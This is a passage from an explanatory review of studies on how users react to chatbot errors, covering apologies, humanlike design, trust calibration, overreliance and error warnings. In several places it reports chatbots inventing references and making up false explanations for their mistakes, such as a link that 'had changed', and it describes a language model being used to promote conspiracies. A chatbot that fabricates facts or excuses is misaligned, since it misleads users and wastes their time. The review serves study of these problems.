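| Invented reference | Explanatory | No | 3.69 |

All three averages were below the midpoint of 4, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an invented reference than after a wrong reservation time. One participant said they would not be angry "because it's one mistake", but would probably not use the chatbot again. Another thought that mixing up a time zone was quite different from making up an entire article.

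The researchers suggest that participants had no clear favourite after the invented reference because there is no good human parallel. A person who makes up something easily disproved may be a compulsive liar, and compulsive liars tend to deny everything when caught, whereas chatbots apologise freely. The preference may also have been too weak to detect. The explanatory apology did better than the rote one (p = 0.04), a difference that would be significant in a single comparison but not after correcting for three.

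Participants who chose the rote apology gave its brevity as their main reason. Across all the mistakes, 19% of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained of unnecessary information, and 12% thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. An explanation can therefore annoy users further, especially those who only want the right reference.

### Is the apology bullshit too?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, three of the researchers on that experiment, also argue in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that chatbots cannot really apologise, and they call a chatbot's apology bullshit. By saying "I apologise", a person accepts responsibility for a wrong and commits herself to behaving better. This requires beliefs about herself and the ability to change her behaviour on purpose, and the three philosophers argue that chatbots have neither. Chatbots produce apologies because people write them in similar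 situations, and they often do so whether or not the user has grounds for complaint. The philosophers compare the result to a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold.

A user who pretends that a chatbot's apology is real learns nothing about the world and only adds detail to an imaginary character. Magnus and colleagues do accept, for the sake of argument, that people can usefully treat a chatbot's statements as if someone had asserted them. If a chatbot names the capital of Peru, for example, the user can take this as a claim about Peru and decide whether to believe it.

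Many users seem to agree that a chatbot can't take responsibility. When *Who's Sorry Now* asked participants how responsible chatbots are for their actions, 39% said chatbots are only programs, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use them.

Magnus and colleagues admit that an apology does not quite fit Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", because it is sincere or insincere rather than true or false. To keep the word, they would have to extend it to include indifference to whether an apology succeeds as an apology.

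However, many chatbot apologies include an explanation, which can be false. The suggestion that a link had changed since the chatbot last checked it is a factual claim about something that never happened. It fits the thinner version of soft bullshit better than the apology does, because the way the chatbot produced it did not depend on whether it was true. In a similar example from Magnus and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot why it could not provide links to its sources, and it replied that links might breach copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected, it withdrew both reasons and gave a different one.

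An explanation can still help if it is true. The explanation for the invented reference in *Who's Sorry Now* is broadly accurate for a chatbot that has not searched for anything. Alice could learn from it to check the next reference too, even if the chatbot is not sorry. Magnus and colleagues also accept that future apologies could be informative. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it had been right, users could learn something about its answers from its apologies. These would still not be real apologies, and the philosophers worry that polished ones could mislead users about what they are talking to.

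### Annoyance at the response

A chatbot can annoy a user twice, first with a falsehood and then with its response to a correction. In one conversation in Erdal's thesis, a user quoted lines from a hymn and the chatbot attributed them to the wrong hymn. The user objected in lower case and got a second wrong title, then objected again and got a third. The user then typed the right title, "Babylon is Fallen", in capitals. The chatbot apologised for the confusion but said the lines did not come from that hymn.

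After producing two sets of wrong lyrics, the chatbot asked for the right ones, received them, and replied that they were indeed from "Babylon is Fallen". The user answered in capitals again. The user had objected only mildly to the first wrong title, and began using capitals after attempts to correct it failed. The laptop user also became blunter with each failure.

This is a problem for a simple version of the expectations explanation. After two dead links, the laptop user had good reason to expect a third, so it should have been less of a shock. But an apology may raise expectations again. The chatbot presented its second link as the correct one, which gave the user a new reason to believe it and made its failure disappointing again. Lost time may be a simpler explanation, because every failed attempt wasted more of the user's time.

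Erdal's way of choosing conversations may also exaggerate how much the response matters. The search only picked up people who objected at least twice, so it missed anyone who left in disgust after the first falsehood. To exclude material such as erotic role play, Erdal also dropped conversations in which more than a fifth of the turns were flagged as toxic, which may have removed some of the angriest users.

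Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, covering more than a year. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of greater use the following week. Signs of strain, such as frustration, rewritten prompts and follow-up clarifications, predicted that students would stop using it. The researchers propose that students get a particular satisfaction from having a failed exchange acknowledged and put right, and call this "repair gratification".

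The apologies may not have caused the students to return, though. A chatbot often apologises because someone has complained, and a student who bothers to complain probably wants to keep using it. With only 36 students, a few persistent ones could also skew the result. Still, the pattern suggests that an error need not drive users away if they can get it fixed.

Students also tended to use ChatGPT less when it declined a task at the outset, and Ammari and colleagues found this at least as damaging as an error. They suggest that a refusal leaves the student with nothing to repair. If the chatbot had told the researcher that it did not know of a suitable article, she would have saved half an hour but might still have been dissatisfied.

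## Does a humanlike chatbot frustrate users less when it is wrong?

Companies often give a customer service chatbot a human name, a face and a friendly manner. This usually makes users more satisfied with a chatbot that makes mistakes, but it does not reliably make the mistakes less frustrating, and it can backfire with customers who are already angry. Such a design encourages users to anthropomorphize the chatbot, which means attributing human traits or mental states to it. If people forgive a colleague's errors because he is human, they might forgive a chatbot more easily if it seems more human.

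### Two opposite predictions

The hopeful prediction is that users will make allowances for a humanlike chatbot because everybody makes mistakes. It draws on a well-known finding that people carry social habits over to computers. *Understanding the Impact that Response Failure has on How Users Perceive Anthropomorphic…* (Diederich, Lembcke and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which people applied ideas about gender to computers and returned their favours. People who do this might also tolerate a chatbot's mistakes as they would a colleague's.

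The pessimistic prediction is that a human name and face will lead people to expect human abilities, so an error will disappoint them more. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Blame the Bot* that people who see a mind in a machine expect it to plan, communicate and recognise emotions, and are more willing to hold it accountable when it does wrong. Diederich's team cites a survey of 80 chatbots and similar agents on French commercial websites, which attributed their failure partly to a mismatch between how human they looked and how little they could do. A text box makes the problem worse because, unlike a menu, it gives users few clues about what the program can handle.

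Both predictions could be right. The researcher knows that her colleague can make mistakes, but she expects him to understand her requests. If a chatbot reminds her of him, she may forgive its mistakes more easily but have less patience when it misunderstands what she wants.

### More frustrating and less frustrating at once

About one in ten users is aggressive towards chatbots, for example by swearing at them when they make errors. Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues ran two online experiments to find out why (*The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, 2023). Some participants used a plain chatbot. Others used one that had a name, a gender and a picture, and wrote in a very friendly way, with emojis, according to TU Dresden's *Stupid computer!* (2024).

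In the first experiment, 175 people used chatbots that worked without errors, and the researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression. The human touches were evidently not annoying in themselves. In the second, 201 people used chatbots that made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors led to aggression, particularly among impulsive users. Perceived humanness, meaning how humanlike users rated the chatbot, had three effects:

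- It directly increased frustration with the errors.
- It increased satisfaction with the service, which in turn reduced frustration.
- It made abuse milder, because frustrated users were less likely to use highly offensive words with a more humanlike chatbot.

"Directly" means that the comparison is between users who are equally satisfied with the service. Among them, those who find the chatbot more humanlike are more frustrated by its errors. But users who find it more humanlike are also likely to be more satisfied, and satisfied users are less frustrated.

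Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose that one extra point of perceived humanness adds 0.3 points of frustration directly. It also adds 0.5 points of satisfaction, and each point of satisfaction takes away 0.4 points of frustration. The overall change in frustration is

0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.1.

If the chatbot is so pleasant that the extra point of humanness adds 0.9 points of satisfaction, the change becomes

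0.3 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.06.

A small difference in how much people enjoy the conversation can therefore determine whether a humanlike chatbot is more or less frustrating overall, so experiments with different chatbots may give different results.

The team had assumed that human attributes would make aggression rarer, but errors by the humanlike chatbot also led to frustration and aggression. The claim that satisfaction reduces frustration also rests partly on assumption. A satisfied user may be harder to frustrate, but a frustrated user will probably also report less satisfaction.

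### Polite users can still be frustrated

Milder abuse does not necessarily mean less frustration, as an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows. In *You are an Idiot!* (2020), Brendel, Greve and colleagues asked 169 people to book a tyre change through a chatbot named Gerd Müller, which had a stock photo of a man. The chatbot first offered an appointment more than a year away, at eleven on a Sunday night. When the user declined, it asked for a better time, rejected the user's suggestion, and finally offered a suitable appointment.

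Everyone encountered the same errors, but Gerd Müller was helpful with some people, apologetic with others and rude to the rest. The rude version blamed users for not accepting its first offer. Afterwards participants rated how frustrating the conversation had been and how frustrated they now felt. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 8.

| Chatbot's manner | Perceived humanness | Satisfaction | Frustration | Users who were abusive |
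|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.96 | 4.52 | 3.81 | 0% |
| Apologetic | 4.26 | 4.83 | 3.72 | 17% |
| Rude | 2.79 | 3.17 | 4.15 | 38% |

Frustration did not differ significantly between the groups, yet more than a third of users abused the rude chatbot and nobody abused the helpful one. One researcher decided what counted as abuse, and included sarcasm and words in capitals as well as insults. The participants were unpaid volunteers who did not need their tyres changed, so real customers may well be ruder. Still, users who are about equally frustrated seem able to behave quite differently, which is a reason not to judge frustration by how much users swear in chat logs.

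### What "humanlike" means in a questionnaire

The researchers expected rudeness to make the chatbot seem more human than helpfulness did, because it displays a wider range of social behaviour, but the rude chatbot got the lowest score for humanness. Their questionnaire may explain why. It measured perceived humanness by asking whether the chatbot seemed competent, polite, appealing and well thought out, and whether it responded well, and many humans would also score badly on those questions.

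A high score on such a scale partly reflects how competent the chatbot seemed. If other studies use similar questions, that would help explain why users who find a chatbot more humanlike are also more satisfied with it.

Errors can also change how human a chatbot seems. In an experiment by Diederich and colleagues, also with 169 people, the chatbot seemed less human and more uncanny when it failed to give a meaningful reply to a valid request. If two people see the same error and one is much more annoyed by it, she may rate the chatbot as less humanlike because she is annoyed. A researcher who looks only at the ratings could then wrongly conclude that the other user was less annoyed because the chatbot seemed more humanlike.

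Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a humanlike or a plain chatbot and comparing the two groups, regardless of how humanlike participants say the chatbot is.

### Angry customers

Crolic and colleagues did this in four experiments, after first studying records of 461,689 chatbot sessions from a telecommunications company's customers in one European country between September 2016 and August 2017. The chatbot had a name, a cartoon portrait of a young woman, and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. Every customer met the same chatbot, so the researchers used how often each customer mentioned its name as a sign of treating it like a person. They measured anger by the share of a customer's words that were angry.

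Customers rated only 34,639 of the sessions, giving an average of 2.16 stars out of five. Among customers who typed angry words, those who used the chatbot's name more gave lower ratings, but using the name made no significant difference among the rest. This is fairly weak evidence that seeing the chatbot as a person caused the dissatisfaction, because customers used the name only about three times per hundred sessions, angry people sometimes use a name sarcastically, and some of the anger arose during the conversation.

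The experiments are more convincing. Participants read a story about a camera they had bought or wanted to buy, then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant". Jamie had a face and wrote as "I". Some participants read a version of the story meant to anger them, which added delays, time on hold and a series of unhelpful representatives. In most cases the chatbot left part of the problem unsolved and promised someone would be in touch.

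| Customer's situation | Measure | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad | Satisfaction | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry | Rating of the company (1–7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry | Intention to buy (1–7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Angry, no warning | Rating of the company (1–7) | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Angry, warned not to expect much | Rating of the company (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.32 |

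Angry customers reacted significantly worse to Jamie on every measure unless they had read a warning. If the groups were equal in size, the differences in satisfaction, company rating and intention to buy in the first three of these experiments were moderate, at between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. Sad customers were significantly more satisfied with Jamie. Crolic and colleagues had predicted that anger and sadness would have different effects, because anger makes people more inclined to blame someone and retaliate.

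One experiment also included a version of Jamie without a face. Angry customers who dealt with this version rated the company 4.69, between the scores for the plain chatbot and the full Jamie. The design made no difference when the chatbot answered the question about the camera and confirmed that it would arrive in time, so angry customers apparently tolerate a humanlike chatbot if it solves their problem.

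The "neutral" and "angry" moods are less distinct than they sound. In a pretest, people who read the "neutral" story about a broken camera averaged 5.46 out of 7 on two questions about how angry and frustrated it would make them. The "angry" story in the later experiments also averaged 5.46. Different people rated the two stories, so the comparison is rough, but it still makes it hard to say how angry someone must be before a chatbot's human name does harm.

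### Do raised expectations explain the harm?

Crolic and colleagues think that a human name and face raise expectations, that the chatbot then performs no better than a plain one, and that angry customers punish the company for the gap. They checked this in the experiment on buying, which had 171 participants in the final analysis. Before the chat, people rated how much they expected the chatbot to take action, be proactive and say calming things, giving the humanlike chatbot, Jamie, an average of 5.50 out of 7 and the plain one 4.94. After the chat, they rated the two about equally, at 3.88 and 4.09. Jamie fell short of expectations by 1.62 points and the plain chatbot by 0.85.

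This is an unusually clear measurement of expectancy violation, but expectancy violation does not fully explain the results. The humanlike design also made the chatbot fall further short of expectations for customers in a neutral mood, but they were no less willing to buy. Falling short seems to do harm only when the customer is angry. But even among angry customers, the statistical link between expectations and buying was small, and it was not significantly stronger than among neutral ones.

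In the final experiment, 302 people were given the angry story, and half of them were warned before the chat that the chatbot would do its best but might find the situation too complex, "so please don't get your hopes too high". Those who were warned expected no more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot, and among them Jamie no longer hurt the company's rating. This is good evidence that raised expectations were part of the problem.

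But the warning did not improve the company's ratings overall. The rating rose from 3.90 to 4.32 for people who met Jamie, and fell from 4.63 to 4.25 for people who met the plain chatbot. Across both designs, the warning turned an average shortfall of 0.99 points into a surplus of 0.24. If the ratings depended only on the shortfall, they should have gone up for both designs. Perhaps some people found it unprofessional for a company to make excuses for its chatbot in advance, which could have lowered the rating because one of its scales ran from "unprofessional" to "professional".

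A similar notice on a general chatbot could therefore make the researcher less surprised by an invented article but no happier with the product.

### Forgiveness or pleasant company

Other experiments support the hopeful prediction. *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) is the closest to the researcher's case because it tested hallucinations specifically, in a customer service setting. False or made-up information made people less satisfied with the service, but the drop was smaller when they perceived the chatbot as more humanlike.

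Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Normality* that this kind of leniency arises because a minor error seems normal when it comes from something humanlike, so users don't look for a cause, which makes them less likely to react badly. Few customers wonder why a shop assistant says "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday", but they may suspect that the whole system is down if an electronic timetable shows the wrong day. Two experiments generally supported the theory. Seeing the chatbot as more humanlike made its errors seem more normal, made users less likely to look for a cause and helped keep them satisfied.

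The researchers conclude that humanlike design matters most for chatbots that run on language models, because these are more likely to make errors than chatbots that follow a fixed script. That advice may serve companies better than their customers, because a user who never asks why an answer was wrong will be slower to learn which kinds of question the chatbot gets wrong.

Neither team reports an effect on frustration. Two related experiments did measure it, and their results conflict. *Anger Against the Algorithm?* (Bellger, Brendel and colleagues, 2024) studied errors by the kind of generative AI that supports people at work. Among its 210 participants, perceived humanness reduced the anger and frustration that an error caused and made the AI seem more reliable. *Who's Bad?* (Hildebrandt, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that perceived humanness had no effect on anger or frustration,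 with or without errors. Perceived humanness did make people less inclined to complain about the chatbot to others, because they felt that it had met their expectations, whereas Jamie had the opposite effect on expectations.

People can also rate a humanlike chatbot higher without being more forgiving of its errors. Suppose they rate their satisfaction with a plain chatbot 5 when it works and 3 when it errs, and with a humanlike one 6 and 4. They prefer the humanlike chatbot in both cases, but an error lowers either chatbot's rating by 2 points. If they were more forgiving of the humanlike one, its rating would fall by less, for example from 6 to 5.

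Riquel, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Even the Wisest Machine Makes Errors*, found that a humanlike design made people more satisfied by giving them more positive emotions. But all 421 participants used a flawed chatbot, so they may have forgiven its mistakes or simply enjoyed the interaction more. In two experiments with 252 people, Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis (2024), in *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, found that perceived humanness raised satisfaction through people's emotions. They had based this emotional effect on people's desire for social interaction, which sounds more like enjoying the interaction than forgiving the mistake. Bernhard's experiment is better evidence of forgiveness, because the error itself did less damage there.

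All the studies in favour of forgiveness described so far share a co-author, Alfred Benedikt Brendel of TU Dresden, so they do not independently confirm one another. *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, by Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, provides support from a separate team. The team showed 286 business students a mobile chat in which a restaurant's booking agent failed to reserve a table, and asked how strongly they would avoid the restaurant in future. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.62 when the agent was a humanlike chatbot, 5.95 when it was a plain one, and lower than both when it was a human.

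The gap between the two chatbots was 0.41 points when the table was for a wedding anniversary. For an ordinary dinner, it was 0.23 points and not statistically significant. In a later experiment, people avoided the restaurant less when a humanlike chatbot made friendly conversation, with phrases such as "Yes, Dear. Happy to help", than when it kept to the task.

### Why the results differ

The sharpest disagreement is between Kuanr's study of a restaurant and Crolic's study of a camera shop. In both, a chatbot failed to help and people judged the business, but giving the chatbot a human name and face improved opinions of the restaurant and worsened opinions of the shop. The most likely reason is mood, since the camera shop's customers were angry before the chat began and the restaurant's customers had no earlier grievance. A human name may make the chatbot seem more like a person, whom angry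 customers can blame and other customers can like.

The researcher could therefore forgive the chatbot at first and be infuriated by it later. She is calm when she asks for a study on night shifts, but when she comes back after half an hour of searching, she is more like the customer who has been on hold. The user in Erdal's thesis who complained about dead links was mild at first but was calling the chatbot "mister" by the third link. Brendel and colleagues exposed people to a series of errors in their 2023 experiment, which may be why they found that humanness both raised and lowered frustration.

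The type of error probably matters too. *Artificial Normality* concerns minor errors, and its argument seems to apply only to errors that a person might make. A receptionist can easily mishear a date, but would hardly offer a tyre change at eleven on a Sunday night more than a year away. Inventing an article, with authors and page numbers, is also an odd mistake for a person. If the researcher thinks no colleague would do this, giving the chatbot a human name will not make the error seem normal.

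Kuanr and colleagues found that a chatbot's human touches made more difference when the occasion was important, which suggests that people can forgive more than trivial failures. But a serious failure can still be an ordinary one, such as being unable to find a table.

People can also expect several things of the same chatbot. Crolic asked people whether they expected the chatbot to take action and calm the customer down, but not whether they expected its statements to be true. A human name could lead someone to expect more initiative and comfort but less precision, because people are more helpful than databases but less exact. The name would then make an unresolved delivery problem more disappointing and a wrong date less so. To test this, researchers would have to ask about both kinds of expectation before the chatbot makes its mistake.

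The answer depends on what researchers measure. Most of the experiments found that humanlike chatbots get better satisfaction ratings, except from angry customers. The results for frustration are much less consistent. One experiment found less frustration with humanlike chatbots, another found no difference, and a third found effects in both directions. Satisfaction ratings cover the whole conversation, including the friendly greeting, so they can stay high even if the error is just as frustrating.

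### A human name does not make a chatbot seem fallible

None of this shows what happens when a user believes a chatbot is fallible. A name and a face are design features, and people can draw different conclusions from them. Crolic and colleagues mention T-Mobile Austria's chatbot Tinka, which had a human-sounding name and an advertised IQ of 18,456. A user could find Tinka charming and still expect it never to be wrong, while another user could see ChatGPT as a faceless machine that often guesses.

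Many people recognize a chatbot's limits even when it has no face. In *Who's Sorry Now*, common reactions to the invented reference on mindfulness included saying that trust would depend on the circumstances (20%), acknowledging the chatbot's limitations (20%) and planning to use it differently (15%).

In the camera experiment, Jamie warned people that it could make mistakes because it was "just a bot". The work chat service Slack introduced its own chatbot with a similar apology. Such a warning lowers expectations by reminding people that they are dealing with a machine, which is almost the opposite of asking them to treat it as a person.

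When a chatbot admits its mistakes may matter as well. The apologetic Gerd Müller said, "Sadly, I still make many mistakes", but only after booking a suitable appointment, so the admission could not have lowered anyone's expectations of the earlier offers. People who read it were not significantly less frustrated than the others.

People may accept an honest admission of fault more easily from a humanlike chatbot. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), 193 people played an investment game with advice from an AI. After bad advice, a humanlike adviser regained more trust by blaming itself than by blaming outside causes. The opposite was true of a machine-like adviser. A humanlike design could therefore help a chatbot that has invented a reference, because it often has no outside cause to blame. But the experiment measured trust, not frustration, and people can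 trust an adviser again while still resenting the time they lost.

The plain chatbots in these experiments are also becoming less like the ones people use. The camera shop's plain chatbot was an "Automated Customer Service Center" that avoided the word "I" and relied partly on menus. ChatGPT has no face, but it writes in the first person and converses fluently on almost any subject. It is already closer to Jamie than to the shop's plain chatbot, so adding a portrait might change little.

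Most of these chatbots failed to help rather than stating falsehoods, which is the biggest difference from the researcher's case. A customer who can't book a table knows it immediately, while the friendly face is still on the screen. The researcher leaves the conversation satisfied, with what looks like the reference she wanted. Crolic and colleagues questioned people right after the chat, as did the researchers who invented Gerd Müller. The researcher would probably have rated her chatbot well at that point. She gets frustrated half an hour later, when she can't find the reference in a library catalogue, and by then the chatbot's pleasant manner may make little difference.

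## Does thinking of a model as fallible lead people to trust the right answers?

People who think a chatbot is likely to be wrong accept fewer of its false answers, but they often reject more of its true ones too. Warnings about errors have worked best in tasks where people could see a mistake for themselves, but nobody can tell from a made-up reference alone that the article doesn't exist. A user could therefore come to expect falsehoods and stop being frustrated by them, but still believe the next false answer.

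### How to measure misplaced trust

People's trust is well calibrated if it roughly matches how likely each answer is to be right. The simplest test compares stated trust with accuracy. If the researcher says she is 95% sure of each of a chatbot's answers and 80% of them are right, she is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

That gap can be zero even if she has no idea which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives her 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If she is 90% sure of every answer, her trust matches the chatbot's accuracy, but she trusts the 10 false answers as much as the 90 true ones.

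In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) call accepting a wrong answer "overreliance" and rejecting a right one "underreliance". Both rates matter because someone who rejects every answer never accepts a wrong one but also misses all the right ones.

How much these mistakes matter depends on the task. Suppose the researcher needs 2 minutes to check an answer, a check always shows whether the answer is right, and each wrong answer she misses loses her 30 minutes later.

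| What she does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 300 minutes |
| Checks everything | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 200 minutes |
| Checks 20 answers at random | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 280 minutes |
| Checks 20 well-chosen answers | 2 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 100 minutes |

The last option takes 40 minutes of checking, plus 60 minutes for the two errors she misses. It takes the least time because the 20 answers she checks contain 8 of the 10 errors.

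Checking an answer takes 2 minutes and saves 30 if the answer is wrong, so it saves time on average when the chance of error is above about 7%. The 20 well-chosen answers each have a 40% chance of being wrong and the other 80 have a 2.5% chance, so only the 20 are worth checking. If she knows only that the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, she can work out that checking everything is better than checking nothing, but not which answers to skip.

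Checking every answer also makes less sense as chatbots improve. If only 2 of the 100 answers were wrong, she would lose 60 minutes by accepting them all and 200 minutes by checking them all.

### Calm but misled

The researcher's mood doesn't change how much time she loses. She loses 300 minutes if she accepts every answer and shrugs off the mistakes, and 100 if she gets angry at the chatbot but checks the right 20 answers.

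People can even be happier with a chatbot that misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it.

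This was deliberate persuasion rather than confabulation, and later corrections could reverse its effect on people's beliefs. But it suggests that users may be satisfied partly because they haven't found out they were misled.

Knowing the subject doesn't reliably protect people either. A 2026 study at Radboud University tested people with chats about *The Lord of the Rings*, varying how fluent the chatbot was and whether it hallucinated. Most participants missed the errors, even though they had passed a quiz on the subject. Passing the quiz doesn't prove they knew the particular facts the chatbot got wrong, but they were better placed than most people to notice.

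### Doubting, checking and using an answer

A user can doubt an answer and use it anyway. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, summarises a review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey of research on hallucinated advice from chatbots. They distinguish three things that researchers often confuse:

- scepticism: recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking
- verification: using other sources to check it
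- reliance: using it in a decision

The researcher might doubt a reference but cite it without checking because her deadline is that evening. In that case, a warning that made her more sceptical would not have changed what she cited.

Yazan and colleagues looked at all three in an experiment with 199 people. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. For example, when asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, it gave some people the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others a wrong one, Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a web search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

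Most people were consistent in whether they checked the chatbot's answers. On non-AI websites, 82 people looked something up for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check, and one participant who used ChatGPT throughout the day said, "I kind of blindly trust it". Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked.

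When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked its answers under certain conditions. But only 54 consulted ordinary websites for some questions and not others, though a few may have been selective in using other AI tools instead.

Checking did not help much either, as people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Sources disagree on the questions used, and the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them. A search should work better for an invented reference, because usually no website confirms it.

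People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so. But a given person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who seeks a second opinion rather than from the second opinion itself.

### Doubt that costs right answers

After each question, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot, which is close to asking how fallible they thought the chatbot was on it. Of everything the researchers measured, including whether the chatbot was right, this perceived difficulty best predicted whether participants agreed with the chatbot.

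When the chatbot was wrong, people who rated a question as one standard deviation more difficult for it had about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly, enough to raise a 30% chance to about 52%. But when the chatbot was right, the same doubt cut the odds to about a fifth, which would lower an 80% chance to about 46%. Over all the questions, people who thought the chatbot would struggle were slightly less accurate.

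By contrast, general trust in chatbots made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Feeling familiar with the topic had the same effects, so people who think they know a subject may be easier to mislead about it.

The difficulty ratings may exaggerate how much doubt matters. Participants gave them after answering, so someone who had rejected the chatbot's answer may have concluded that the question was hard.

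The chatbot was also wrong half of the time, which is far worse than most users would experience on everyday questions. The same level of doubt does far more harm with a more accurate chatbot. Suppose someone rejects 30% of a chatbot's answers, regardless of whether they are right. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, she rejects 15 wrong answers and 15 right ones. If only 10 are wrong, she rejects 3 wrong answers and 27 right ones.

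Understanding terms related to AI and chatbots seemed to help people doubt the chatbot more selectively. Participants who said they understood more of these terms were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right. They were no more likely than others to check its answers, so perhaps they were better at judging what they found. But the overall benefit was small and not statistically significant.

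### Warm and polite chatbots

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendly manner makes people accept more wrong answers. They gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Both chatbots gave the same facts and links.

Participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm. The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance without people noticing, since only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining their decisions. But warmth increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much. That result just missed statistical significance, and the effect across all answers was not significant. If warmth had any effect, it probably made people more inclined to agree in general. Participants were not significantly less accurate with the warm chatbot, even on the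 questions it got wrong.

Manner also mattered in an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, described in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. An AI health assistant gave false information to 477 people, who found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. This was true even of absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

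On the other hand, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's hallucinations when it was polite (*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*). Politeness differs from warmth, since a chatbot can be courteous without using emojis or praising every question. Still, the results make it hard to say that a pleasant chatbot is always more misleading. If warmth does encourage agreement, though, a design that makes customers more satisfied could also make them less careful.

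### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar notice with 508 people in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined a friend who wanted advice on sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and read a conversation about it with a chatbot called ChatAI. Half also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality.

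The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their existing attitudes towards chatbots mattered far more. One reason may be that people didn't absorb the notice, since 55% of participants failed a check on what they remembered about the chatbot's sources. But the notice had no significant effect on those who passed, either.

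Everything ChatAI said was correct, so the study didn't test whether such notices help people catch errors. It may even be good that people didn't lose trust in accurate information. To judge a notice fairly, researchers have to show people both true and false answers.

A second experiment by Greussing and colleagues, with 1,059 people, suggests that many users are already a little sceptical of chatbots. Participants read the same correct information from either ChatAI or a human scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). Here, scepticism only led people to give less credit to a right answer, though a general suspicion of chatbots may be reasonable.

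Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were genuine, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning made people better at detecting hallucinations without significantly reducing their belief in genuine answers. A company would hope for this result from a notice, but participants who have to rate the accuracy of every answer probably pay more attention than people using a chatbot at work.

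Liao and Sundar's experiment suggests that a notice lowers trust only if it gets people to do something. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was required for some of them and optional for the rest, nearly half of whom clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button.

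People who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with. Because the assistant's information was false, we also can't tell from the experiment whether the button would have reduced trust in true answers. A button that confirmed true answers could raise trust in them, which would be more useful than a general loss of trust.

### Warnings that people can act on

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the first experiment, 175 students pretended to be doctors and classified pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative, depending on whether they had more dark or light cells. An imaginary AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about 10, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

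The researchers told one group that 20% of the recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. The table's recommendation counts are averages derived from the published error rates. The last column shows how often people thought, after the task, that the AI had been wrong. It was actually wrong 17% of the time.

| What people read | Wrong recommendations followed (of 10) | Right recommendations rejected (of 50) | Estimated error rate |
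|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 2.9 | 0.5 | 22% |
| "80% correct" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 35% |
| "20% wrong" | 1.3 | 0.8 | 27% |

People who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed fewer than half as many wrong recommendations as people who read no figure, but rejected hardly any more of the right ones. The difference in wrong recommendations followed was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI's errors. By then, the group that read no figure had begun to follow the AI more. The group that read "80% correct" fell in between and did not differ significantly from either other group.

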